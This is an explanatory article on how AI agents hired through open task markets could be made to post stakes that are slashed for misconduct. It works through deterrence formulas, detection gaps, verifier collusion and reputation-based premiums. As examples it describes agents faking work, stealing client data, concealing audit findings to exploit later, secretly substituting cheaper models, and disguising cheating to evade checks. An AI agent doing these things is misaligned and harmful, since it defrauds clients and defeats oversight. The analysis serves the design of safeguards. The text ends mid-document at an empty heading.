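# Collateral and slashing in markets where AI agents are hired for tasks: how stakes are set, forfeited and combined with reputation

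## Agent task markets and the proposal to make agents post collateral

In an agent task market, AI agents do paid jobs for people or other agents. An AI agent here is a program that uses a language model to plan work, operates tools such as a code editor or a web browser, and returns a result. A client advertises a job, agents offer prices, and the winning agent does the job and collects the fee. Each agent has an operator, the person or organisation that runs it and usually supplies its money. The standard examples are software jobs, such as fixing a bug, writing a patch or checking a program for security holes.

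Some researchers have proposed that agents in these markets lock up money, called a stake or collateral, before they start work. An agent that behaves gets the stake back after the job, much as a tenant gets back a deposit. If someone establishes that the agent cheated, the market takes some or all of the stake, a penalty usually called slashing. The proposals mainly target integrity violations, meaning deliberate misconduct such as faking work, hiding findings or stealing. They are less clear than they should be about whether agents should also lose money for honest failures.

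### Why checking, suing and banning fall short

Economists have long studied the principal–agent problem, which arises when one party hands a task to another whose motives may differ from its own. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, applies it to AI agents and adds that much depends on how easily anyone can verify the result. Mathematical proofs and code with good tests are easy to verify because a machine can check them. Open-ended research is hard to verify, so the client needs either an agent it already trusts or expensive human review. Security audits are also difficult, because a report that lists no vulnerabilities looks the same whether the agent searched thoroughly or barely searched.

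A client who inspects only the delivered work will miss some kinds of misconduct. Tomašev and colleagues list, for example, an agent that completes the task but also plants a hidden weakness for later use, and one that steals the data it received for the job.

An agent's track record helps clients judge it, though less than a human contractor's would. Singh (2026), in *What is ERC-8004?*, an explainer for the blockchain infrastructure company Alchemy, notes that a model update can change an agent's behaviour overnight, so earlier reviews may no longer apply. Skill in one kind of work is also weak evidence of skill in another, since an agent that has learned to pass a familiar set of tests may not be able to do much else.

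When a job goes wrong, the client cannot sue a piece of software. It has to sue the operator, who may be in another country and may never have given a name. For a small job, a lawyer would cost more than the fee. Subcontracting makes recovery harder. If agent A hires agent B, and B passes part of the work to agent C, Tomašev and colleagues note that A has no contract with C and can only hold B liable, and B must then pursue C. They regard existing liability arrangements for AI agents as unsatisfactory and warn of an "accountability vacuum" in long chains. But a bank that hires an agent from a large software company under a signed contract can sue that company, so it probably doesn't need a stake.

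On an ordinary online marketplace, one company keeps the accounts and reviews and can ban an agent, and a card network can reverse a payment. An open market may instead run on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers share so that no single participant can rewrite it. Markets use blockchains because nobody is in charge of them, so there may be no company that can ban an agent. Even if a marketplace does ban one, the agent's operator may be able to return under a new account.

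If an agent has posted a stake, the market already holds the money when a dispute begins, so nobody has to find the operator or win a judgment in a foreign court to collect it. Somebody still has to decide whether the agent cheated.

### The parts of an open market

Three pieces of infrastructure recur in plans for these markets: x402 for payments, ERC-8004 for identity and track records, and ERC-8183 for holding a client's money during a job. None requires the hired agent to post a stake.

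The first, x402, lets a program pay as part of an ordinary web request. In Coinbase's *How x402 works*, the server answers a request with a price, the client signs a payment and repeats the request, and a go-between called a facilitator verifies the payment. The server then does the work, has the facilitator settle the payment, and returns the result. The client has therefore paid before it sees what it bought. Coinbase started the protocol, and the Linux Foundation (2026) announced in July that a new foundation with 40 members, including Visa, Mastercard, Stripe and Google, had taken it over.

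x402 records a payment. The sample request in its *Payment Schemes* contains the price, the currency, the recipient's address and a time limit, but no deposit from the seller. One of the three payment schemes does require money to be set aside in advance, but the documentation has the buyer provide it, by funding a channel and drawing on it for many small purchases. The channel is a prepaid account in which a seller that delivers poor work has nothing to lose.

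ERC-8004 deals with who an agent is and what others have reported about it. (An ERC is a proposed standard for programs on Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains.) De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, laid out three public registries:

- The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file with its name, its description and the addresses where other programs can reach it.
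- The reputation registry stores feedback from clients.
- The validation registry is for verdicts from independent checkers, who might rerun the job or examine a cryptographic proof that the agent ran the right program.

Anyone can register an agent without a deposit. The registration file does not require the operator's legal name, which may make operators harder to sue. In the later text on Ethereum's standards site, the identity number is "censorship-resistant" and its owner can transfer it. The standard mentions stakes only for checkers, who put up their own money when they rerun a job under one suggested form of validation. Each validation service must write its own rules for rewarding and slashing these checkers, because the standard does not cover them.

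The registries have grown quickly. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every identity and feedback entry on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026 and counted more than 170,000 registered agents. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file with at least one live service. Xiong and colleagues also found that the ratings were cheap to manipulate. They found no working deployment of the validation registry, the part of ERC-8004 that would tell a client whether anyone had independently checked an agent's work. By September, according to Singh, its developers had withdrawn it for rework.

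The third piece is escrow, in which a third party, or a program on a blockchain, holds the client's payment until someone accepts the work. The draft standard *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, February 2026) gives each job a client, a provider (the agent that does the work) and an evaluator. The client and provider agree on a price, the client pays it into the escrow program, and the provider submits a reference to the finished work. The program pays the provider if the evaluator marks the job complete and refunds the client if the evaluator rejects it. A claim made after the deadline also refunds the client if the evaluator has not acted. The record shows who held each role, the price, the deadline and how the job ended.

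Only the client puts up money. If a provider copies the client's customer list while doing a $200 job, and the evaluator notices and rejects the work, the provider forgoes the fee but keeps the list. Losing the fee is a real penalty, but it is limited to $200 however much the list is worth. A stake would put some of the provider's own money at risk in addition to the fee.

Crapis and colleagues mention staking in a warning about the evaluator, who can accept or reject work arbitrarily and whose decision nobody can appeal. They advise relying on reputation or staking for high-value jobs. In the *ERC-8183* thread on the Ethereum Magicians forum, a developer suggested that evaluators could post a minimum stake and lose it if they are consistently bad. The standard also allows hooks, which are optional programs that run before and after each step of a job. Crapis and colleagues suggest using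 a hook to turn away providers with poor reputations or to impose "additional safeguards" on them. In one of their examples, a currency-conversion job, a hook takes the converted tokens from the provider before it can submit its work. A similar hook could presumably collect a stake, but its developer would have to decide how large the stake should be and when the provider would forfeit it.

### AgentReputation

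In *AgentReputation*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), computer scientists at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, propose a framework in which an agent's record determines how much collateral it must post, which jobs it can get, which data and tools it can access, and how much scrutiny it faces. They criticize existing reputation systems for using a single score, which combines debugging with security auditing and counts a pass from an automatic scanner the same as a pass from an expert.

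The framework has three layers. In the functional layer, clients describe jobs, agents do them and verifiers check the results. The reputation services layer turns those checks into records and uses the records to make decisions. The blockchain and storage layer protects against tampering. Large files stay in ordinary storage, while short cryptographic fingerprints of them go on a blockchain, so that later changes to a file can be detected. Chishti and colleagues considered plain signed logs but judged them inadequate, because a signature proves who wrote an entry without stopping whoever keeps the log from deleting unfavorable entries.

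Every job comes with a verification regime, a stated method for checking the result, such as automated tests, a scan for known security flaws or, in medicine, a physician's review. Each check produces an evidence event with seven fields: the agent, the task, the regime, the outcome, the strength of the regime, the time, and an integrity field for any later dispute, reversal or financial penalty. Strength means how much the check reveals and how hard it is to fool. In an example ranking from Chishti and colleagues, static analysis (a program that scans code without running it) is the weakest, automated tests are stronger, and expert review by someone actively trying to break the work is the strongest.

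The events feed into reputation cards, and an agent has a separate card for each kind of work. A card covers success rates, the quality of the checks behind them and how recent they are. Strong and recent evidence weighs more. The design is incomplete here, because it ranks expert review above a test run but doesn't specify by how much, which a weighted score requires. Chishti and colleagues list measuring the strength of evidence as an open problem.

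The policy engine reads the cards and ranks the candidates for a job by their record in that kind of work. It also sets their access to data and tools, determines how closely they are checked, and can raise or lower the collateral they must post. Slashing goes on an agent's record, which lowers its reputation and leads to heavier checking on later jobs.

### Two agents and a $10 million contract

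Chishti and colleagues illustrate all this with two imaginary agents. Agent α has done 500 debugging jobs with a 92% success rate, all verified by automated testing. Agent β is newer. It has 50 debugging jobs at 88% and 30 security audits at 85%, and human experts reviewed the audits. (The figures are made up, and 85% of 30 is not a whole number.)

A client wants a security audit of a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds and moves money by fixed rules. The contract belongs to a financial service and handles $10 million in assets. The client requires both manual review by experts and adversarial testing.

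A system with one score per agent would probably pick α, which has done several times as many jobs and has a higher success rate. Labelling jobs by type would help only partly. Suppose α has also done 10 security jobs, which automated scanners checked. If the system uses the type of job but ignores the type of check, its score won't show whether those ten jobs reflect real skill at auditing or what Chishti and colleagues call "superficial pattern matching."

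The policy engine requires a security-auditing card with expert-reviewed work on it, so α's 500 debugging jobs don't count. That leaves 10 scanner-checked jobs for α against 30 expert-checked ones for β, so β ranks higher. The engine can then reject α or let it take the job with a high stake. Chishti and colleagues call the extra amount a risk premium, which α must post because less is known about its work. β posts only the standard stake because its record leaves less room for doubt.

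Whichever agent gets the job, if it commits an integrity violation, its stake is slashed and its security card receives a negative mark. It would then have to rebuild trust under rigorous verification. If β instead finds four critical vulnerabilities, and both the verifiers and the client confirm them, its security card gets stronger. α can build up its own card by taking security jobs where less is at stake and doing them well under expert review.

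The scenario makes a good case for separate cards but a weaker one for the stake, because Chishti and colleagues describe the trigger for slashing in two different ways. In the scenario it is an integrity violation, while in their general description of the policy engine, agents can lose collateral for "poor performance." β fails about 15% of its audits, presumably without cheating, so if poor performance is the trigger, it could forfeit money on roughly one job in seven. If only integrity violations count, an honest β is safe, but so is an honest α that misses a serious hole through lack of skill. The original doubt about α was about its skill, and a high stake that it can lose only by cheating gives the client no compensation if α turns out to be a bad auditor.

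The paper gives no formula for the stake. It does not define "standard" or "high" in numbers, or relate either to the $10 million in the contract, the fee or what an agent could gain by cheating. Chishti and colleagues call their system a conceptual framework, and they have not built it or reported any experiments. For agents with no record, they mention higher stakes, restricted trial jobs and demonstration tasks, but leave the right balance to later research. They also acknowledge that an agent and a verifier could agree to pass bad work, and suggest random assignment of verifiers and independent cross-checks to counter this.

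### Bonds in *Intelligent AI Delegation*

The Google DeepMind paper makes a similar proposal but describes the procedure in more detail. Tomašev and colleagues want the agent to post a financial stake into escrow before it starts work, particularly in markets where results are subjective and hard to verify. The work is then presumed to be done properly unless the client challenges it within a fixed period, which requires posting a matching bond. If an automatic procedure cannot settle the dispute, it goes to a panel of human experts or AI agents, which either releases the stake or slashes it.

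The matching bond discourages frivolous complaints, but it also makes a challenge more expensive when the agent's stake is larger. A client with little cash might therefore have to accept bad work from an agent that posted a lot of collateral. Tomašev and colleagues do not discuss this.

They do discuss errors discovered after the challenge period has closed. By then the agent has its collateral back, so the remaining penalty is a retroactive cut to its reputation. They expect this to give agents that care about future work a reason to correct the error. Reputation also has a role in their framework similar to that of the policy engine in AgentReputation. Agents with little trust face caps on transaction value and mandatory oversight, while agents with a good reputation work with little interference.

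Tomašev and colleagues don't give a figure for the stake either. They write that it is meant to ensure "rational adherence", which presumably means that it should be large enough that a self-interested agent gains more by keeping the contract than by breaking it.

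## The smallest stake that makes cheating unprofitable

Gary Becker's 1968 essay on crime, later reprinted as *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), gave economists a way to work out how large a penalty must be to make cheating unprofitable. It treats breaking the law as a choice like any other. A person offends if the expected benefit, after allowing for the chance and size of the punishment, exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Becker argued that some people become criminals because their benefits and costs differ from other people's, not because their basic motivation does.

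The same reasoning applies to an agent's operator, who collects the gains and supplies the stake. Suppose there is a single job and the operator cares only about its average profit. The market checks the work and slashes a fixed amount if the agent fails the check. Checks are sometimes wrong, so an honest agent sometimes fails too.

- If the agent works honestly, the operator expects to lose the slashed amount times an honest agent's chance of failing.
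- If the agent cheats, the operator pockets the gain from cheating and expects to lose the slashed amount times a cheating agent's chance of failing.

The fee and the ordinary costs of the job appear in both cases and cancel out. Cheating therefore adds an expected loss equal to the slashed amount times the difference between the two chances of failing. That difference is the detection gap, and cheating does not pay when

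slashed amount × detection gap ≥ gain from cheating.

Suppose an agent could gain $20,000 by cheating, and that a cheating agent fails the check 50% of the time and an honest one 10% of the time. Cheating raises the chance of failing by 40 percentage points, so the slashable stake must be at least $20,000 / 0.4 = $50,000. At exactly $50,000, the operator expects to lose $5,000 either way. Cheating brings in $20,000 but costs $25,000 in expected slashing, while honest work costs $5,000 in expected false slashes. The stake in a real market should therefore be somewhat higher.

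### Why the gap matters and not the chance of being caught

A market that overlooked false slashes would set the stake at $40,000, which is the $20,000 gain from cheating divided by the 50% chance of catching a cheat. The expected penalty for cheating would then equal the gain. But an honest agent would lose an average of $4,000 to false slashes, so the operator would still be $4,000 better off cheating than being honest.

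Legal scholars know this problem from wrongful convictions. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, note that in the standard theory, convicting an innocent person weakens deterrence as much as acquitting a guilty one. They argue that wrongful convictions weaken it more if people dislike risk or feel losses more keenly than gains, as a small operator with most of its money in one stake may well do.

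If rewards and penalties depend only on whether an agent passes or fails a check, no stake can deter a profitable way of cheating that doesn't raise the chance of failing. *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols* (Qazi, 2026) proves this for networks that pay strangers to supply storage, wireless coverage or computing. For example, a check that catches 90% of cheats is useless if 90% of honest agents fail it too.

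An agent usually has several ways to cheat, each with its own gain and its own gap. Qazi divides the gain by the gap for each of them, under every set of conditions the provider might face, and calls the largest result Γ (gamma). With no reputation to lose, the condition for a single job becomes

slashed fraction × stake ≥ Γ.

A less lucrative way to cheat can set Γ if it is harder to detect. Suppose the agent in the example could also skip the most tedious part of the work, saving $1,500 and raising its chance of failing by only two percentage points. The ratio is $1,500 / 0.02 = $75,000, so this shortcut requires a larger stake than the $20,000 theft. Qazi also measures each gap against the best disguise available to the cheat, since a check may catch clumsy cheating but miss careful cheating. The full condition counts the income a provider would lose along with its reputation as a second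 penalty, which reduces the stake needed.

### Checking fewer jobs and slashing less

A $50,000 stake is enough only if the market checks every job and can take the whole stake. If it checks only half of the jobs, chosen at random, a cheating agent fails 25% of the time and an honest one 5%. The gap halves to 0.2, so the required stake doubles to $100,000. If the market also takes only half of the stake after a violation, it must require $200,000.

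Qazi's general rule starts from Γ, the stake needed if every job is checked and cheating forfeits the whole stake. The required stake is Γ divided by both the share of jobs checked and the fraction of the stake slashed. The rule holds only if the agent cannot tell in advance which jobs the market will check. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) proposes a market where owners of graphics cards sell AI computing. It meets this condition by selecting the jobs to audit with a public random number that appears only after the worker has delivered its result.

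Checking costs money, so a market has a reason to check rarely and ask for more collateral. In Becker's analysis, if offenders care only about the average outcome, society saves money by catching almost none of them and punishing those few very severely. In the example, checking one job in a hundred would require a stake of $5 million to deter a $20,000 theft, and honest agents would bear the cost of locking it up. By Becker's analysis, operators who enjoy risk also respond more to the likelihood of punishment than to its size, so rare checks backed by huge stakes would deter them less than the formula implies.

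Slashing half of a $200,000 stake deters cheating as well as slashing all of a $100,000 stake, but it ties up twice as much money. Qazi concludes that a designer should slash everything and ask for the smallest stake that works. Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference*, explain that existing systems for checking AI computation take only a fraction because two honest runs of the same language model can differ slightly on different hardware, and full slashing would wipe out an operator over a false alarm. Partial slashing protects honest operators only if the market doesn't raise the stake to compensate, since losing half of $200,000 to a false alarm still costs an operator $100,000.

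Partial slashing also weakens the deterrent on later jobs. After losing half of a $200,000 stake, an operator has $100,000 left at risk. If the market lets it keep working without topping up, the expected penalty for cheating falls to $10,000 a job while the gain remains $20,000. Shang and colleagues calculate how much larger the initial stake must be to prevent this. In their example, the market checks 1% of the work and slashes 20% of the stake each time it catches cheating, and the provider has a 95% chance of staying for the next round. The stake must then be about 4% larger than the one-job condition implies. This extra amount grows without limit as the chance of staying approaches 100%. The market can avoid the problem by requiring the operator to refill its stake before the next job, as Qazi assumes.

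### Why the fee is a poor guide

The fee affects the required stake only if the agent can lose it. If the client's payment is still in escrow when the agent fails the check, the fee adds to the penalty, so $5,000 in escrow could lower the stake in the first example from $50,000 to $45,000. Lin and Zhang rely mainly on this effect. Their market holds back a worker's recent earnings, and they require that the sum of the deposit and unpaid earnings, multiplied by the audit rate and the detection rate, be at least the gain from cheating. They treat false alarms as a separate constraint, outside this inequality. Leaving them out makes almost no difference when an audit catches 90% of cheats and wrongly flags 0.1% of honest jobs, but it would understate the penalty needed if the audit wrongly flagged 10% of honest jobs.

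One common way to cheat is to skimp on the work. This saves an agent at most the cost of doing the work properly, which is less than the fee as long as honest work is profitable. Lin and Zhang therefore use the fee as a cautious estimate of the gain from cheating. They add that a worker could gain more than the fee in other ways, such as reselling customers' prompts, and they send outside workers only jobs whose data the customer has agreed to expose.

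Agents that handle valuable data or money have more to gain from cheating. If the customer list from the $200 job in the previous section is worth $20,000 to a thief, then at a gap of 0.4 the agent needs a $50,000 stake, 250 times its fee. Suppose an agent auditing the $10 million smart contract finds a flaw, leaves it out of its report and later uses it to take 1% of the money. It gains $100,000, which requires a stake of $250,000 at the same gap. Taking 10% would require $2.5 million. These larger gains are a reason to ask for more collateral on high-stakes jobs, even from an agent with an excellent record.

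The client's loss can be much larger than the agent's gain. An agent that sells a secret for $5,000 may do $1 million of damage. At the same gap, a $12,500 stake would deter the sale but cover little of the client's loss. The agent's gain may also come entirely from outside the market, where whoever sets the stake can't see it.

### AgentCity's risk tiers

Ruan and Zhang (2026) give dollar figures for this in *AgentCity*, a design for an economy of agents with different owners. The agents write the working rules as programs on a blockchain, and humans settle disputes. A large job, called a mission, breaks down into tasks, and the agent that wins a task locks up a stake for it.

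The calculation begins with the chance that checkers detect cheating. Three checkers examine each task, and the system accepts the result if two agree. Ruan and Zhang assume that an honest checker has a 50% chance of noticing a subtle manipulation, such as an answer in the right format with the wrong meaning. If all three are honest and judge independently, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875. If one is colluding, the chance falls to 0.75. If two or more are colluding, they control the vote and the chance of detection is zero.

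Next comes the chance of collusion. Ruan and Zhang assume that each checker has a 12% chance of being willing to collude, so there are no colluders 68% of the time, one 28% of the time, and two or more 4% of the time. Weighting the detection rates accordingly gives an effective rate of 0.805. The system slashes 33% of the stake, so the minimum is

stake = gain / (0.805 × 0.33) ≈ 3.76 × gain.

For a high-risk task, they assume that a cheating agent could capture the mission's entire value. For a $100,000 mission, this gives a stake of $376,259, or 3.76 times the mission's value. They recommend a threefold safety margin in practice, which raises the stake to $1,128,776. In one paragraph of their appendix, they describe the 3.76 multiple as already including this margin, but the arithmetic shows that it does not. For lower tiers, they assume that one task gives access to a smaller share of the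 value.

| Risk tier | Share of mission value at risk in one task | Minimum stake, $100,000 mission | With threefold margin | Prototype stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7.5% | $28,219 | $84,658 | $0.38 |
| Medium | 25% | $94,065 | $282,194 | $1.25 |
| High | 100% | $376,259 | $1,128,776 | $5.00 |

The prototype stakes are placeholders for testing. Ruan and Zhang calculate that the lowest stake deters cheating only when the cheater would gain less than about ten cents, and they warn against relying on any of the stakes where real money is involved.

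Most of the multiple comes from partial slashing. If the system took the whole stake, about $124,000 would deter the same $100,000 theft.

The detection rate is more doubtful, because the formula counts a manipulation as detected if a single honest checker notices it. Under a two-of-three vote, the other two could still approve the work. If rejection takes two votes, the chance of detection is 0.5 with three honest checkers and 0.25 with two. The overall detection rate then falls to about 0.41, and the minimum stake rises to about $738,000. The formula also ignores false alarms. Even at the original detection rate of 0.805, if checkers wrongly failed 10% of honest work, the difference between the detection and false-alarm rates would fall to 0.705 and the minimum stake would rise to about $430,000.

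Ruan and Zhang did not measure the inputs. The 12% collusion figure assumes that 90% of agents would be willing to collude without deposits, and that a registration deposit, worth $2.50 in the prototype, reduces this to 12%. They concede that such a deposit would barely deter a serious attacker. If agents respond half as strongly to the deposit as assumed, the minimum task stake becomes $509,119.

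Ruan and Zhang also test the case where the checkers make the same mistakes, which seems likely when all of them run on the same language model. Three checkers that always agree are no more effective than one, and the stake rises to $631,145. Using five checkers instead of three raises the effective rate to 0.934 and lowers the stake to $324,293, but running the checks costs about 1.67 times as much. They recommend five for high-risk missions worth $100,000 or more, so the $376,259 stake in their main example assumes fewer checkers than they recommend at that value.

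### Estimating the gain and the gap

To set a stake, a market needs to estimate what an agent could gain by cheating. This is fairly easy for skimping. An operator that promises to run an expensive language model but secretly uses a cheaper one saves roughly the difference in their prices. Shang and colleagues put this saving at 15–40% of the fee, though it depends on the models and how the service prices them. For theft, the market can start with what the agent can access during the job: the balance it can spend, the resale value of the data, or the money in the contract it is auditing. Restricting that access lowers the potential gain and may be cheaper than demanding a larger stake.

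The gap is harder to estimate because it takes two measurements. The market could plant a mix of jobs it knows to be honest and jobs it knows involved cheating, then count how many of each fail the check. Lin and Zhang want independent auditors to publish both rates for every model and type of hardware. In a trial on a working network, they sent 16 requests to two models under settings meant to make the output repeatable, and the answers matched word for word within each model. This suggests that rerunning a job is a good check on uniform hardware, but they acknowledge that 16 requests are far too few to estimate a false-alarm rate.

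Shang and colleagues went further in measuring how visible cheating is. They compared three sizes of the open model Qwen2.5, used as the promised models, with nine cheaper substitutes, and combined signals such as word patterns and response times into a suspicion score between 0 and 1. Replacing a model with a more compressed version of itself scored about 0.55 when every answer came from the substitute. The score rose toward 1 as the substitute became much cheaper to run. A suspicion score is not a detection gap, but the swaps that save the most are also the easiest to spot, so a modest swap could be the one that sets Γ.

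The kind of work also matters a lot. Qazi expects the gap to be close to its maximum where a provider must produce a cryptographic proof, for example that it still stores a file. Where a market can only check samples of the output, as with AI computation, better-disguised cheating can shrink the gap toward zero. A security audit by an agent probably belongs in the second group, since it mainly produces a written report.

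The stake is proportional to the gain, so if the true gain is twice the estimate, the market needs twice the stake. An error in the gap matters more when the gap is small. If the market overestimates the gap by 0.1, the stake needs to be 12.5% larger when the true gap is 0.8, but twice as large when it is 0.1. AgentCity's threefold margin would cover an effective detection rate as low as 0.27 if the estimate of the gain is right.

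Sampling error can easily be this large. Suppose a market tests 100 planted cheats and 100 honest jobs, and 50 of the cheats and 10 of the honest jobs fail. The estimated gap in failure rates is 0.4, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.29 to 0.51, so the stake needed to deter a $20,000 theft could be anywhere from about $39,000 to $70,000. A cautious market would use the higher figure. If instead 12 cheats and 8 honest jobs fail, the estimated gap is 0.04 and the formula gives a stake of $500,000. The interval now includes zero, so it is possible that no stake would be enough, and the market would do better to spend its money on improving the check.

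## Asking for more collateral when little is known about the agent

The deterrence formula includes the gain from cheating and the detection gap, but not the agent's record. If α and β could both steal $20,000 on the same job, and the same check would catch them equally often, the formula gives them the same stake. The risk premium that Chishti and colleagues want from α therefore needs a separate justification. There are at least three possible justifications, which lead to different stakes but all depend on what the market can learn from a record.

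### From a record to a number

The policy engine in AgentReputation looks up how many jobs of the relevant kind an agent has done, how strictly verifiers checked them and how recent they are. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) distinguishes the level of a reputation, meaning how good the results are, from its maturity, meaning how much evidence supports them. A 90% success rate over 10 jobs has the same level as one over 1,000, but much less evidence supports it.

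Chishti and colleagues give no formula for combining these facts. The following is an illustration, not their method. It begins by treating every failure rate between 0 and 100% as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. In practice this means adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each agent's record. If the totals are then *s* successes and *f* failures,

estimated failure rate = f / (s + f)

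standard deviation = √( s × f / ((s + f)² × (s + f + 1)) ).

β has 26 successes in 30 expert-checked audits, so its totals are 27 and 5. Its estimated failure rate is 5/32, or about 16%, with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. Suppose that α passed 9 of its 10 security jobs. Only automated scanners checked them, so the market counts each as 0.3 of a job. That leaves 2.7 successes and 0.3 failures, or 3.7 and 1.3 after the imaginary ones. The estimate is 26%, with a standard deviation of 18 points.

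A cautious market could add one standard deviation to each estimate, which gives about 0.22 for β and 0.44 for α. If the stake is proportional to the result, α posts twice as much as β, even though α failed a smaller share of its checks.

| Agent | Estimated failure rate | Plus one standard deviation | Stake relative to β | Stake relative to β, 15% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β, 26 of 30, expert review | 0.16 | 0.22 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
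| α, 9 of 10, scanner jobs counted at 0.3 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| α, 9 of 10, scanner jobs counted in full | 0.17 | 0.27 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Newcomer with no record | 0.50 | 0.79 | 3.6 | 1.3 |

The doubling comes more from the assumptions than from α's record. The weight of 0.3 is invented, and if scanner jobs counted in full, the premium would shrink from 100% to about 20%. The uniform prior matters just as much, because it implies that an unknown agent fails half of its jobs. In *Quantifying Trust*, Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026) simulate a market for AI services and assume that agents fail 15% of the time on average. With their distribution as the prior (last column), α posts only 1.2 times as much as β, and a complete newcomer only 1.3 times as much. An established market could, and probably should, estimate the prior from its own past entrants.

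Older jobs should also count for less. If each of β's audits counted as half a job, its number would rise from 0.22 to 0.27. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) proposes a stricter rule, under which agents would publish a reliability figure with the test behind it and an expiry date. A change to the underlying model would void the earlier evidence and require a new test. Under the uniform prior, β's stake would then rise to 3.6 times its old level after every model update. An operator might put off an update that fixes real faults to avoid the larger stake.

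The records may be too poor to support this. *AgentValve* (2026) reports that more than 98% of the feedback entries in the ERC-8004 registries on three blockchains contain neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task. A policy engine could rarely establish from them what the job was, let alone how anyone checked it. Tomašev and colleagues point out that an agent can also inflate its record by accepting only simple, low-risk work, so the engine should also consider how difficult past jobs were.

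### Covering the client's loss

One reason for a premium is to protect the client when the agent fails. But if a failure would cost the client $10,000, a $10,000 stake covers the loss whether the agent fails 5% or 50% of the time. The failure rate becomes important when the stake is smaller than the loss and someone else bears the difference.

Hua and colleagues propose such an arrangement in their Agentic Risk Standard, for jobs in which an agent handles the client's money. An underwriter, who acts as an insurer, estimates the chance of failure, decides how much collateral the agent must post and quotes the client a price for cover. If the agent fails, the underwriter reimburses the client and keeps the collateral toward the cost. In their simulation the collateral is

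money at risk / (1 + e^(−k(p − m))),

where *p* is the estimated failure rate, *m* is the rate at which the agent must post half the money, and *k* controls how sharply the requirement rises around that point. Agents with low estimated risk post little and agents with high estimated risk post nearly everything.

With *m* = 0.2 and *k* = 10, one of the settings tested, and $10,000 at risk, β would post about $3,900 and α about $6,500, based on estimated failure rates of 16% and 26%. The underwriter's average loss would be around $950 on β and $920 on α. Before any markup, the client would therefore pay nearly the same for cover on either agent, because α's extra collateral offsets its extra risk. This calculation ignores the standard deviation. An underwriter with many separate jobs can do that because its overestimates and underestimates should roughly cancel out, but a client with one large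 job has more reason to worry about the spread.

False alarms in the risk estimate raise collateral most for good agents. If the underwriter wrongly flags 20% of the jobs that would have gone well, an agent that really fails 5% of the time appears to fail 24% of the time, and its collateral rises from about $1,800 to $6,000. For an agent that fails 40% of the time, the same error raises collateral only from about $8,800 to $9,600.

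Hua and colleagues ran 5,000 simulated jobs at each setting and concluded that heavier collateral reduces participation. That result follows partly from their assumption that a provider's willingness to post collateral falls steadily from 90% when the amount is negligible to 10% when it equals the full sum. Some of their results also don't fit the conclusion. Clients bought cover least often, on about 11% of jobs, under a schedule that requires almost no collateral from an agent with a 15% failure rate, probably because cover costs more when the agent posts less.

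In another set of runs, the collateral requirement prevented roughly 15–20% of failures. Riskier jobs required more collateral, so providers turned them down more often.

### Making weak agents decline the job

An operator often knows more about its agent's failure rate than the market does, and a stake can make use of that knowledge. Suppose a job pays $5,000 and requires a stake of $20,000, and an agent that fails loses both. Leaving aside the cost of doing the work:

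- An agent that fails 10% of the time expects 0.9 × $5,000 − 0.1 × $20,000 = +$2,500.
- An agent that fails 40% of the time expects 0.6 × $5,000 − 0.4 × $20,000 = −$5,000.

The better agent takes the job and the worse one declines. The break-even failure rate is the fee divided by the sum of the fee and the stake, or 20% here. To turn away every agent that fails more often than some limit *q*, the market sets

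stake = fee × (1 − q) / q.

This formula does not include the market's own estimate of the agent. Two unknown agents can face the same stake, and the good one will accept it. β could be exempt from the stake because its record already serves the same purpose.

This sorting works only if the market slashes stakes for failure. If it slashes only for integrity violations, the weak agent expects to earn $3,000 on the job and the strong one $4,500, so both accept. Raising the stake to $1 million could deter them only through the cost of locking up the money and the risk of a false slash. Of the two slashing triggers in AgentReputation, therefore, only "poor performance" lets the premium sort agents by competence, but it also makes honest mistakes expensive. In the example, even the strong agent loses an average of $2,000 per job in slashed stakes.

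The operator also has to know how good its agent is. Mittal argues that language models are poor judges of their own competence, and that the typical failure in these markets is a fluent, confident and wrong answer from an agent that does not intend to deceive. An operator that believes its agent fails 10% of the time, when the true figure is 40%, will take the job and discover the error only when it loses its stake. Operators with good test logs can judge an agent's competence better than the model itself can, but an operator entering a new line of work may have none.

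Lending offers some evidence that collateral can separate safe borrowers from risky ones. In one family of economic models, a bank offers a choice between a low-interest loan with a lot of collateral and a high-interest loan with little. Safe borrowers choose the first because they think they are unlikely to lose the collateral. Capra et al. (2009), in *Moral hazard and credit screening*, tested this in a laboratory and found that suitable combinations of collateral and interest did separate borrowers by risk, even with moral hazard, where borrowers can behave differently once they have the loan.

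An agent market could offer a similar choice between the $5,000 job with the $20,000 stake and the same job for $2,000 with no stake. The strong agent expects to earn $2,500 from the first offer and $1,800 from the second, so it posts the stake. The weak agent expects to lose $5,000 on the first and earn $1,200 on the second, so it takes the lower fee. The better agent is therefore the one with collateral at risk, whereas in AgentReputation it is the more doubtful agent.

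Both patterns exist in real lending. *Tests of ex ante versus ex post theories of collateral* (Berger, Frame and Ioannidou, 2011) compared two explanations for why banks take collateral: that it reveals what borrowers privately know about their own risk, and that it gives them a reason to behave well after they receive the money. The study used a credit registry with some information about borrowers' risk that the lenders did not have. The incentive explanation dominated overall, but the private-information explanation held for customers the lender had known only briefly, who are the closest match to a new agent. However, borrowers who fail to repay lose their collateral even if they were honest, so this evidence supports sorting only in markets that slash stakes for failure.

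### Replacing a reputation the agent doesn't have yet

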